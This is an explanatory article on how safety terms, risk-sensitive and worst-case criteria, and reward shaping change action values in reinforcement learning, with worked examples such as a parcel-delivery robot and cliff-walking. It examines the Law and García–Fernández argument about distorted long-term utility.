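# Safety terms in reinforcement learning objectives and the distortion of action values

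## Returns, action values and the ordinary objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent chooses between actions by comparing numbers that estimate how much reward will follow each action in the long run. A designer who wants the agent to avoid crashes or heavy losses can add a safety term to the objective, which changes these numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) objects that in one group of such methods "the true long term utility of the actions are lost". Judging that objection requires a fairly exact understanding of what the numbers are and how an agent obtains them.

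### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, as described in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step, the agent observes the state s of its surroundings and picks an action a. One step later, it receives a reward r, which is a single number, and enters a new state s′. The outcome may be random, so the environment is defined by the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

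One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go home to recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery and runs flat, someone has to rescue it, and the reward is −3. The −3 penalizes a mishap, but it is part of the task as the designer first defined it. The task reward is the reward signal in that original form. A safety term is anything added to the objective later to discourage harm or risk. Task penalties and added safety penalties can be mathematically identical, so telling them apart requires knowing what the designer took the task to be.

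Sutton and Barto advise that the reward signal should convey what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them and still lose the game. Safety terms do not always fit this advice. A penalty for crashing expresses something the designer wants, but a penalty for driving near walls is closer to an instruction on method, and the agent will trade it off against the rest of the reward as if avoiding walls were an end in itself.

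### Return and value

The discounted sum of the rewards from time t onwards is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Discounting also keeps the return finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Many other tasks break into episodes that end, such as games or trips. In those tasks γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

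A return is a random quantity, so the same action from the same state may bring 10 one day and −20 the next. The term is not always used consistently. García and Fernández, for example, define the return as an expected sum and then take its expectation in their next definition. Keeping returns and expected returns separate is useful when discussing safety, because a return has a spread and a worst case that a single expected value doesn't capture.

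A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in s, whether or not π would have picked it, and follows π from then on. An agent with the action values for its current state can take the action with the highest value without a model of how the environment works.

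Each return contains the next one, because Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The values therefore obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γQ^π(s′, a′) ]

Here E stands for the average over the possible rewards r and next states s′, and over the next action a′ that π selects. An action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of what comes after. The best attainable values, Q∗, satisfy a version in which the agent always takes the best next action:

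Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

In a finite problem, some policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. There may be several such optimal policies, but they all share the same Q∗.

The Bellman equation implies that changing the reward in one place also changes the values of the states and actions that lead there. Suppose a designer puts a penalty of 100 on entering some state, and under the agent's policy a certain action leads there two steps later with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the value of that action drops by 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9, although the action itself does no harm and its immediate reward has not changed.

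Action values can change without changing the agent's decisions. If a designer adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, every value rises by c/(1 − γ) and the ranking of the actions stays the same; Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise. In an episodic task, adding a constant can change the ranking. A robot that gets −1 for each step in a maze has a reason to leave quickly. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the robot earns 1 for each step it stays inside, so it does best never to leave.

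### Learning the values from experience

An agent seldom knows the probabilities of its environment, so it has to estimate the values from what happens to it. It could wait until an episode ends and compare its estimate with the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate after a single step, with the agent's own next estimate standing in for the rest of the return. The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error:

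δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a commuter who leaves the office expecting the journey to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the commuter reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects to need another 35 minutes. With minutes as the reward and no discount, the error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10. The commuter can raise the first estimate immediately, before the journey ends at 43 minutes.

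Two algorithms apply the idea to action values. Each keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a) and, after every step, moves one entry a fraction α of the way towards a new target.

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. The second action, a′, is the one the agent takes next, so the table comes to hold the values of the policy the agent is following, including its lapses. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the target uses the best next action in the table, whatever the agent then does, and the table approaches Q∗. Sarsa is therefore an "on-policy" method and Q-learning an "off-policy" one. Singh et al. point out that an off-policy method, unlike an on-policy one, can at least in principle keep exploration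 separate from control, because it may update on hypothetical actions.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state and action, and step sizes α that shrink at a suitable rate. It also covers undiscounted tasks that are sure to end in a goal state. The most demanding condition is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this may seem strong, but say that under their assumptions no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy with a weaker condition. If an agent stops trying an action in some state, out of caution or for any other reason, the guarantee no longer applies, and the table entry for that action keeps the value from its last update.

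Sarsa and Q-learning can learn different values for the same action in the same environment. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example, the agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal with a cliff between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a step over the edge gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Both agents usually take the action with the highest value but, with probability 0.1, pick one at random to explore. The Q-learning agent learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and random moves occasionally sent it over. The Sarsa agent learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward while learning. If the probability of a random move were gradually reduced to zero, both agents would settle on the path along the edge.

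The objective in this experiment has no safety term. The Sarsa agent keeps away from the edge because its values are calculated for a policy that sometimes acts at random, and walking along the edge is a bad choice under that policy. Both sets of values are correct for their own policies, so "true long-term utility" is defined only once we specify which policy the agent will follow after the action.

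### Risk neutrality and rare disasters

The ordinary objective is to find the policy with the largest expected return. Expected return is then the optimality criterion, the quantity that ranks policies. García and Fernández call this criterion risk-neutral because it does not depend on the variance or higher moments of the distribution of rewards. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, still start from this objective before adding constraints.

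Sutton and Barto state a "reward hypothesis", on which every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards. An expected value weights each outcome by its probability. Someone who wants to give the worst outcomes more weight than that must either reject the hypothesis or hold that the rewards were wrong and that better ones would make the expected value reflect this concern.

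Expected return weights each outcome by its probability. A loss of 1,000 with a probability of one in ten thousand lowers it by 0.1, the same as a certain loss of 0.1. Rare disasters therefore count, but so little that a small gain on ordinary days can offset them. This is why, as García and Fernández observe, maximising long-term reward need not prevent rare large losses. A learning agent would face a further difficulty even if the criterion were perfect. After 1,000 trials of an action that carries this risk, there is about a 90% chance that the loss has never occurred, in which case the agent's estimate does not reflect it at all.

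For example, a robot with a parcel to deliver might have three options. The short route returns 10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot falls and the return is −20. The long route returns 7 for certain. Staying put returns 0. Returns are not discounted. The episode ends with the trip, so no later policy affects the action values, and Sarsa and Q-learning would learn the same ones.

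| Action | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 (95%), −20 (5%) | 8.5 | 42.75 | 5% |
| Long route | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean return of the short route is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Its variance is the mean of the squared returns, 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 400 = 115, minus the square of the mean, 72.25, which gives 42.75. The mean returns are the action values under the task reward alone, or task values for short. A risk-neutral agent compares only task values, so it takes the short route, whose task value is 1.5 higher than that of the long route.

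Once the agent's value estimate for the short route reaches 8.5, a safe trip produces a temporal-difference error of +1.5 and a fall produces an error of −28.5. Safe trips are nineteen times as common as falls, so the corrections cancel on average (0.95 × 1.5 = 0.05 × 28.5). The long route would be the better choice only if the return after a fall were worse than −50 or, with that return left at −20, the chance of a fall exceeded 10%.

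If the robot makes the trip hundreds of times and −20 accounts for all the losses from a fall, including repairs and lost deliveries, the designer has little reason to object to the short route, which returns about 850 per hundred trips against 700 for the alternative. The designer has more reason to object if the robot makes only a few trips, or if −20 was a rough guess at the penalty for harm that nobody can repair. Over ten trips, the chance of at least one fall is already 40%. A designer who finds that unacceptable can correct the task reward, or keep it and look for another way to account for safety.

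García and Fernández sort the methods of safe reinforcement learning into those that change the optimality criterion and those that keep it and change how the agent explores. The border is porous, as they note, because a new criterion also changes which actions the agent tries. For the robot with the parcel, the main possibilities are these:

- rank the routes by their worst outcome, or by the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, so that the −20 counts for more than its 5%;
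- subtract something for variability, such as a multiple of the 42.75;
- charge an extra penalty for each fall, or set a limit on how often falls may happen, a constrained form that Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the prevalent one in recent years;
- leave the objective alone and change how the robot selects its actions, for instance through a teacher's advice or a separate measure of risk.

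## What it means for an action's true long-term utility to be distorted or lost

The last option for the robot with the parcel was to leave the objective alone and change how the robot selects its actions. Law (2005) argued for an option of this kind in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at McGill University. Law gave three short reasons against making an agent cautious by transforming its action values. García and Fernández repeated them ten years later in almost the same words, and the phrase about true long-term utility comes from the third reason.

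### The argument and its premises

Law was referring to several earlier methods. Heger's version of Q-learning updates each value using the worst outcome, Sato and Kobayashi subtracted a penalty for variance, Geibel penalised the probability of reaching a fatal state, and Neuneier and Mihatsch gave extra weight to results that were worse than expected. García and Fernández apply the three reasons to the last two of these methods. In their closing discussion, they extend the complaint about lost utility to most methods that change the optimality criterion. In a summary table, they list it as a drawback of worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria but not of constrained criteria. However, they note that one way to solve a constrained problem is to turn it into an unconstrained one, so constrained criteria may share this drawback.

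Each reason takes up only a sentence or two in either work. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. If an agent updates its values by a conservative criterion, its policy may be too pessimistic.
2. The worst thing that can happen to an agent may have high utility in the long run and yet be fatal in the short run.
3. Transformed action values no longer contain the true long-term utility of the actions.
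4. Therefore the agent should leave its action values untouched and take account of risk in some other way.

The conclusion also assumes that somebody has a use for the original values once the agent has stopped ranking actions by them. This is often true. A designer may want to know how much utility the robot gives up by being cautious (1.5 per trip, if it takes the long route), or may want to relax the caution later without retraining the robot. But if nobody needs the original values, the third premise gives no reason to avoid transforming them.

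### Pessimism and fatal outcomes

The first premise holds for some criteria but not others. If the robot ranks its options by their worst outcome, it compares −20 for the short route, 7 for the long route and 0 for staying put, and sensibly takes the long route. But if the long route also had a one-in-a-million chance of returning −1, the robot would always stay put. An extra penalty for each fall would not have this effect, because the amount it subtracts from a route's value depends on how likely a fall is. Calling a criterion "too pessimistic" also assumes that there is a right amount of caution, and neither the thesis nor the survey gives a way to determine it.

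The second premise is harder to interpret. A fatal outcome already counts in the return, because the episode ends and the agent collects nothing more. An agent that dies on its first step cannot go on to a high return, so the premise, read literally, can be true only if the reward leaves something out. García and Fernández reproduce an example, a grid devised by Geibel and Wysotzki in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Some squares are error states, which the designer has marked as harmful. Entering one ends the episode without any negative reward, so an agent that dies loses only the goal reward it might have earned. If γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away with a 10% chance of death on the way is worth 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729, while a safe goal eight steps away is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478, so the agent will head for the dangerous goal. Its values are correct for the reward it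 has, and the obvious repair, adding a penalty for dying, would change them.

A more charitable reading is that an action can have a high expected return even though one of its possible outcomes is fatal. This is true of the short route, but it is an objection to ranking actions by expected return, and it supports changing the action values at least as well as it supports keeping them.

Law's introduction gives a better version of the premise, that reinforcement learning usually takes place over many "reincarnations" of the agent, whereas a real robot seldom gets a second life. Suppose that a fall destroys the robot and that the −20 covers only the trip on which it happens. If the designer has planned N trips and the robot always takes the short route, it attempts an average of (1 − 0.95ᴺ)/0.05 trips, with an expected value of 8.5 each. For eight planned trips the expected total is 57.2,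 slightly more than the 56 it would earn on the long route. The long route is better for nine trips, by 63 to 62.9, and for a hundred, by 700 to 169. The values of 8.5 and 7 are correct for a single trip, but they omit the reward that a destroyed robot would have earned on later trips.

So the premise can be right that there is an error, but the error lies in where the episode ends. A designer who treats the robot's whole service life as one episode can keep expected return as the criterion and still get a cautious robot. This does not fix the early period of learning, which was Law's main concern. Before the robot has fallen, neither its original values nor any transformed ones will reflect the danger if it learns both from experience alone.

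### Changed rankings, unrecoverable values and missing data

The third premise combines at least three things that could go wrong. To distinguish them, we can call the values an agent learns after the designer adds a safety term its modified values. If the designer subtracts an extra 40 from the robot's reward for each fall, the modified value of the short route is 8.5 − 0.05 × 40 = 6.5, and that of the long route is still 7.

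The short route has the higher task value, but the penalty gives the long route the higher modified value. This reversal is hardly a defect in itself, since the designer added the penalty to change what the robot does. It becomes a defect if the penalty is too large, or if it also reverses choices that have nothing to do with safety.

A second complaint is that the task value can no longer be recovered. An agent whose table contains only 6.5 cannot work back to 8.5, because the same 6.5 would result from a task value of 7.5 and a 2.5% chance of a fall, or from a task value of 6.5 and no chance of a fall. The agent could add the 2 back if it also stored the probability of a fall, or it could keep a second table for the task reward. García and Fernández accept the general point when they discuss methods that use a risk measure to guide exploration. These methods learn the value function separately,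 so the optimal values can still be recovered later. Whether the value is lost in this sense therefore depends on what the agent stores, and a safety term does not prevent it from storing more.

The third complaint is about missing data. Once a robot prefers the long route, it stops taking the short one, and its estimate of the short route's task value stops changing. If it had fallen on one of only two short trips before switching, the estimate would stay at −5, far from the true value of 8.5. A second table doesn't help, because the robot collects no new data to put in it. Watkins and Dayan's convergence guarantee no longer applies, because it requires the robot to keep trying every action.

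These complaints come apart, as a few variations on the example show.

| What the designer does | Changed ranking | Unrecoverable task value | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges 10 extra per fall; the robot stores only modified values | No (8 against 7) | Yes | No |
| Charges 40 extra per fall; the robot stores only modified values | Yes (6.5 against 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Charges 40 extra per fall; the robot also keeps a table of task values | Yes | No | Yes |
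| Adds no charge but forbids the short route | No | No | Yes |

The bottom row matters for Law's conclusion because a designer who follows the advice to leave the values untouched, and makes the robot cautious only by restricting its choices, still ends up without the data. Any method that keeps an agent away from an action will lose some of this data. Law's method reduces the loss because it selects actions at random, with probabilities that depend partly on risk, so risky actions become rare but still occur.

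### The policy behind a "true" value

The phrase "the true long-term utility of an action" is also incomplete, because that utility depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards, as in the cliff-walking example.

Suppose the short and long routes begin at a fork, and walking to the fork brings no reward and carries no risk. Counting only the task reward, walking to the fork has a task value of 8.5 if the robot will then take the short route, as the best reward-collecting robot would. The task value is 7 if the robot is cautious and will take the long route.

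A cautious robot can make a bad decision if it treats 8.5 as the true value and 7 as a distorted one. Suppose it could do another job instead, with a guaranteed return of 8. It compares 8 with 8.5, walks to the fork, becomes cautious there, and earns 7. Nobody has altered its values, but it would have done better with values that took its own caution into account.

The two algorithms from the previous section differ in this respect. If the robot updates its values on the task reward but always takes the long route, Q-learning's estimate will approach 8.5, provided the robot has tried the short route often enough, and Sarsa's will approach 7. Law used risk-directed selection with both algorithms. Sarsa's update includes the value of the next action, and the risk measure affects which action that is. With Sarsa, the agent therefore learns the values of a partly risk-averse policy, even though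 the update rule contains no safety term. "Leaving the action values untouched" is literally correct only for an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

### A change to the reward that loses nothing

Some changes to the reward alter every action value without doing harm in the long run. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified the main class of such changes. The paper examined reward shaping, which gives an agent additional rewards to help it learn faster. Shaping had sometimes led agents to pursue the additional rewards at the expense of the task.

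Their solution starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra rewards along a path largely cancel. Over the first two steps from s₀ they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and over n steps to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing as n grows. In a task that ends, the designer can remove it by setting the potential of every final state to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Hence for every policy π and every action a,

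Q′(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the value with the extra rewards included. All the actions in a state shift by the same amount. If the fork has a potential of 5, the robot's values there change from 8.5, 7 and 0 to 3.5, 2 and −5. The ranking is the same, the short route is still ahead by 1.5, and anyone who knows Φ can recover the task values by adding 5.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task is a special case of potential-based shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. The same constant can make a robot linger in a maze because a constant potential is not zero at the exit.

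The cancellation is a problem for a safety term. If a designer gives squares near a cliff edge a potential of −5 and all other squares a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9, stepping up to the edge brings an extra reward of −4.5, as the designer intended. But staying there for another step brings +0.5, and stepping away brings +5. Discounted to the start of the excursion, these rewards sum to −4.5 + 0.45 + 4.05 = 0, so the later rewards cancel the whole penalty. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the individual rewards around such a loop need not be zero, but their discounted sum reduces to the same boundary term for every policy.

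The designer could keep the robot from getting the 40 back by giving the fallen state a potential of −40 and ending the episode there. The value of the short route would then drop to 6.5. But this breaks the rule about final states, and the "potential" is then just the extra penalty for falling.

To be effective, a safety term has to lower the value of the short route by more than 1.5 relative to the long route, but a potential-based term lowers both equally. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other transformation may make the agent's policy suboptimal for the original task, unless one assumes more about the environment. Such transformations don't always change the policy. For example, an extra penalty of 10 per fall is not potential-based, yet the robot still takes the short route, though the same penalty could change its choice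 if the probability of falling were different. A designer who wants a guarantee that the optimal policies will stay the same in every environment therefore can't use a safety term that could improve them.

However, a potential can still affect behaviour while the agent is learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports Wiewiora's result that potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the agent's first guess at its values and then training on the original reward. A low potential near the cliff therefore acts as a pessimistic first guess, which further experience can correct. But if the guess is so low that the agent never goes near the cliff, the agent never gets the experience needed to correct it, and the missing-data problem returns.

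A potential may also depend on the action. The shift then differs between actions in the same state, so the stored values can be in the wrong order. With a potential of 3 on the short route and 0 on the long route, the robot would store 5.5 and 7. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the agent must remove such potentials from its final values to be sure of choosing as it would have without them. Here, the robot would add 3 back to the short route's value before comparing the two, which recovers the task values exactly even though the stored ranking had changed.

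### Whether the task reward was ever the true utility

The discussion so far has treated the task reward as the measure of an action's true utility. One might object that a designer who adds a safety term is admitting that the task reward left something out. If the designer cares about harm, action values that ignore it were never the true utilities.

Suppose the designer of the parcel robot decides that the return after a fall should have been −60 all along, to cover the repair and the lost customer. The task value of the short route is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5. Adding a penalty of 40 to the old reward also gave 6.5, and the robot's experience and behaviour would be the same in both cases. So 6.5 is a distorted value if the old reward defines the task, but the correct value if the new one does.

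*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* distinguishes the objective reward that the designer receives from the reward given to the agent, and notes that an agent may serve the designer better if the two differ. On this view, giving an agent values that measure the designer's utility inaccurately can still be the best choice for the designer.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show that caution can be part of the reward from the start. Their agent crosses a small grid that contains a goal and a fire, and it slips sideways with probability 0.35. They specified two acceptable policies, both extremely careful. Next to the fire, the agent moves at right angles to the direction it wants and waits for a slip to carry it forward. An algorithm then computed a reward function that made these policies optimal. With this reward, Q-learning quickly found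 one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that did not quite match either one. The agent trained on the computed reward was cautious because of its ordinary action values, with no added safety term.

I think a defender of Law would reply that the original number is still useful even if the objection is right. A delivery company that cares about both parcels and falls may still want to know how many fewer parcels it delivers because of its caution.

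### What a reward can express

The objection assumes that a designer can keep correcting the reward until it covers everything that matters. This is possible if the reward hypothesis is right and every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

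- Completeness: given any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse a preference.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

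The first four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, guarantee a utility for each complete history. A designer could define the reward at each step as the resulting increase in utility, but that reward might depend on the whole history up to that step. The fifth axiom lets the designer write the utility of a step t followed by a history h as r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where γ(t) is a discount and the reward r(t) depends only on the step. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

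Some ordinary attitudes to safety violate these axioms. For example, a designer might want as much reward as possible but accept no more than a 3% chance of a fall. The short route has a 5% chance, so this designer prefers the long route. Suppose the robot instead tosses a coin and stays put on tails. Taking the short route on heads then gives a 2.5% chance of a fall and a mean return of 4.25, compared with a mean return of 3.5 for the long route. The designer now prefers the short route, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems in general, and another in which such a problem violates continuity.

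Continuity also fails for someone who wants more deliveries but thinks that no number of them could make up for an injury. For that person, any mixture with even a tiny chance of injury is worse than doing nothing, and a certain delivery is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as doing nothing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. A designer may be willing to give up such goals, but doing so is a substantive commitment about harm.

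Abel and colleagues had reached a related result by asking which sets of policies a reward can single out as optimal. Suppose there are two states, two actions in each, and a designer who will accept any policy that takes different actions in the two states. If the actions do not affect which state comes next, a policy's value is the sum of a contribution from each state. The two acceptable policies therefore have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well, so no reward can single out the acceptable pair. Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and in nearly every condition they tested, some sets could not be singled out by any reward.

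Bowling and colleagues reply that the two-state example violates their fifth axiom, and cite later work by Abel and others in which a richer description of the state resolves it. Another response is to give the agent several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional reward. According to Bowling and colleagues, this extra range requires violating at least one of their axioms.

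Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a designer who wants one particular policy, with a fixed action in each state, can always find a reward that makes it optimal. Getting the robot to take the long route is therefore easy. It is much harder to find a reward that ranks every policy as the designer would, which matters because a learning agent often ends up with a policy that is not optimal. They proved that, when a designer has several rewards to balance, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes rules that put one reward strictly before another, or require one to reach a threshold first, except in degenerate cases.

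Skalse and Abate also considered the standard economic model of risk aversion, in which a person maximises the expected value of a concave function of the outcome, so that each further gain counts for less than the one before. They proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two rewards that rank all conceivable histories in the same way have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. Therefore, no reward can have a return equal to, say, the logarithm of the original return.

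They allow an exception for some environments that branch like a tree, and a single trip by the parcel robot is simple enough to qualify. Replacing −20 with −60, while leaving 0, 7 and 10 unchanged, is a concave transformation of the return, and it has the intended effect. But suppose the robot makes ten trips a day and the designer mainly wants the day's total to stay above zero. Whether the short route is worth the risk on the last trip then depends on how much the robot has already earned. A reward that depends only on the current trip cannot represent this, although one that also depends on the running total can. If the robot's state does not include the running total, neither its task values nor any modified values can equal this designer's utility, so adding a safety term could not have caused the loss of that utility.

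## Values based on the worst case or the worst fraction of outcomes

If a designer cannot tolerate a fall, the simplest change to the parcel robot's objective is to rank the routes by their worst possible outcome. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a learning algorithm. Most researchers in the field took expected value for granted as the criterion, and Heger wanted to alert them to its dangers.

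### Values that can only fall

Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning ("Q-hat learning"), keeps a table of action values as Q-learning does but updates it differently. Heger worked with costs. Written for rewards, as García and Fernández give it, the update is

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) )

After each step, the agent computes the same target as in Q-learning. It replaces the current entry with the target only if the target is lower, so entries never rise. The update uses no averaging or step size. The target takes the maximum over next actions because the agent controls what it does next, while the minimum keeps the worst result the environment has produced so far. With enough experience, each entry falls to the worst return that could follow the action, provided the entries start high enough.

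Suppose that every entry in the parcel robot's table starts at 20 and that the robot always takes the action with the highest entry. Trying the long route once lowers its entry to 7, and staying put once lowers that action's entry to 0. A safe trip on the short route lowers its entry to 10, which is still the highest, so the robot keeps taking the short route. Its first fall comes on the 20th short trip, on average. The fall lowers the short route's entry to −20, and the robot takes the long route from then on. The algorithm therefore makes the robot cautious only after an accident. If the entries had started at 0, the long route's entry could never have risen to 7, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer that route to staying put.

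If falls carried an extra penalty, the robot could recover the short route's task value by also storing the probability of a fall. A robot that stored a value of −20 for the route would need both that probability and the return from a safe trip.

García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's that compares two policies in an environment with three states. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ, while policy μ always returns 310 + 2γ. So π is better by 1 in expected return, but μ is better by 266 in the worst case. Many people would give up 1 in expected return to avoid the chance of ending up 266 worse off, so the worst-case criterion looks sensible here. But it would still rank μ first if π had an expected return of 3,110 and the same worst return. The designer could not tell from the table how much expected return μ gives up, because the table contains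 only worst returns.

### The agent that jumped off the cliff

In 2003, Gaskett tested Q̂-learning on a cliff-walking grid with random outcomes. According to Law, an agent that always took the highest-valued action learned to jump off the cliff from the start square.

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, that a fall gives −100 and ends the episode, and that every path to the goal carries some chance of a fall. If the agent takes one step, the worst case is that it then falls, for a total of −101. If it takes two steps, the worst case is −102. Jumping at once gives −100, so it has the highest worst-case value. This value does not depend on the probability of reaching the goal, so the agent would jump even if only one crossing in a million ended in a fall.

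This result depends on the discount factor γ. A fall one step later contributes −100γ, so the worst case of taking one step is −1 − 100γ, which is below −100 only if γ is greater than 0.99. With γ = 0.9 it is −91, and the agent walks, but only because walking delays a fall that it treats as inevitable.

Law also reports that Q̂-learning found a risky path very close to the edge when the agent selected some of its actions at random. Law does not explain this, but the reason may be that the update takes a maximum over next actions, which values each state as if the agent will always choose the best action. If only the agent's own random moves could take it over the edge, neither the worst-case values nor those of ordinary Q-learning would reflect that danger.

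Gaskett concluded that this degree of pessimism suits only games against an adversary. A chess player can reasonably expect the opponent to pick the most damaging reply, but an agent walking near a cliff slips by chance. A year earlier, Mihatsch and Neuneier had also called the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive" in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

As a compromise, Gaskett proposed β-pessimistic Q-learning, which mixes the best and worst next actions:

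Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ( (1 − β) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

With β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. With β = 1 it differs from the worst-case algorithm, although García and Fernández, and also Law, equate the two. The minimum in Gaskett's update is over the agent's next actions, and the step size α still averages over chance outcomes. The values are those of an agent that expects to take its worst available action with probability β at every later step. A parcel robot that is already at the fork has no later actions, so the risky short route keeps its value of 8.5 whatever β is, and the robot would take it even with β = 1.

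Near a cliff, however, the worst action is to step off. With β = 0.5, an agent that has to pass four squares along the edge expects only a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of getting past them. This may be why Gaskett's compromise helped so little. Law reports that with β = 0.5 the agent was as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning, although it reached the goal in some cases.

### Uncertainty about the model

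The short route's 5% chance of a fall stays the same however long the robot practises. If the designer doesn't know whether the chance is 2% or 12%, more data can settle the question. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) illustrates the difference with an automated taxi. The taxi doesn't know at the start of the day which roads are busy, but it can find out. Traffic lights and pedestrians cause random delays however much it learns.

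In the mid-2000s, Iyengar and also Nilim and El Ghaoui developed robust Markov decision processes, which apply the worst case to uncertainty about the model and keep the average for chance. The designer specifies a set M of models that might be correct, and the agent looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over m in M of E[ return | π, m ]

If the designer believes that the chance of a fall on the short route is between 2% and 12%, the robust value of that route is 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 20 = 6.4, and the robot takes the long route. If the range is 2% to 8%, the robust value is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, and the robot takes the short route. Heger's criterion gives −20 in both cases. As the robot gathers data and the range narrows around 5%, the robust value rises towards the task value of 8.5. But a robot that starts with the 2% to 12% range takes the long route, so it never gathers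 that data.

Most of the pessimism in a robust value comes from the choice of M. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent with a single parameter that sets how many models it considers, and therefore how pessimistic it is. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues consider deterministic environments, where the agent picks the sequence of actions with the highest worst-case return over every environment compatible with its data and prior knowledge. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) adapts Q-learning to a finite list of candidate models, and shows that such a list can approximate some infinite sets, including the set of all models within a certain distance of an estimate.

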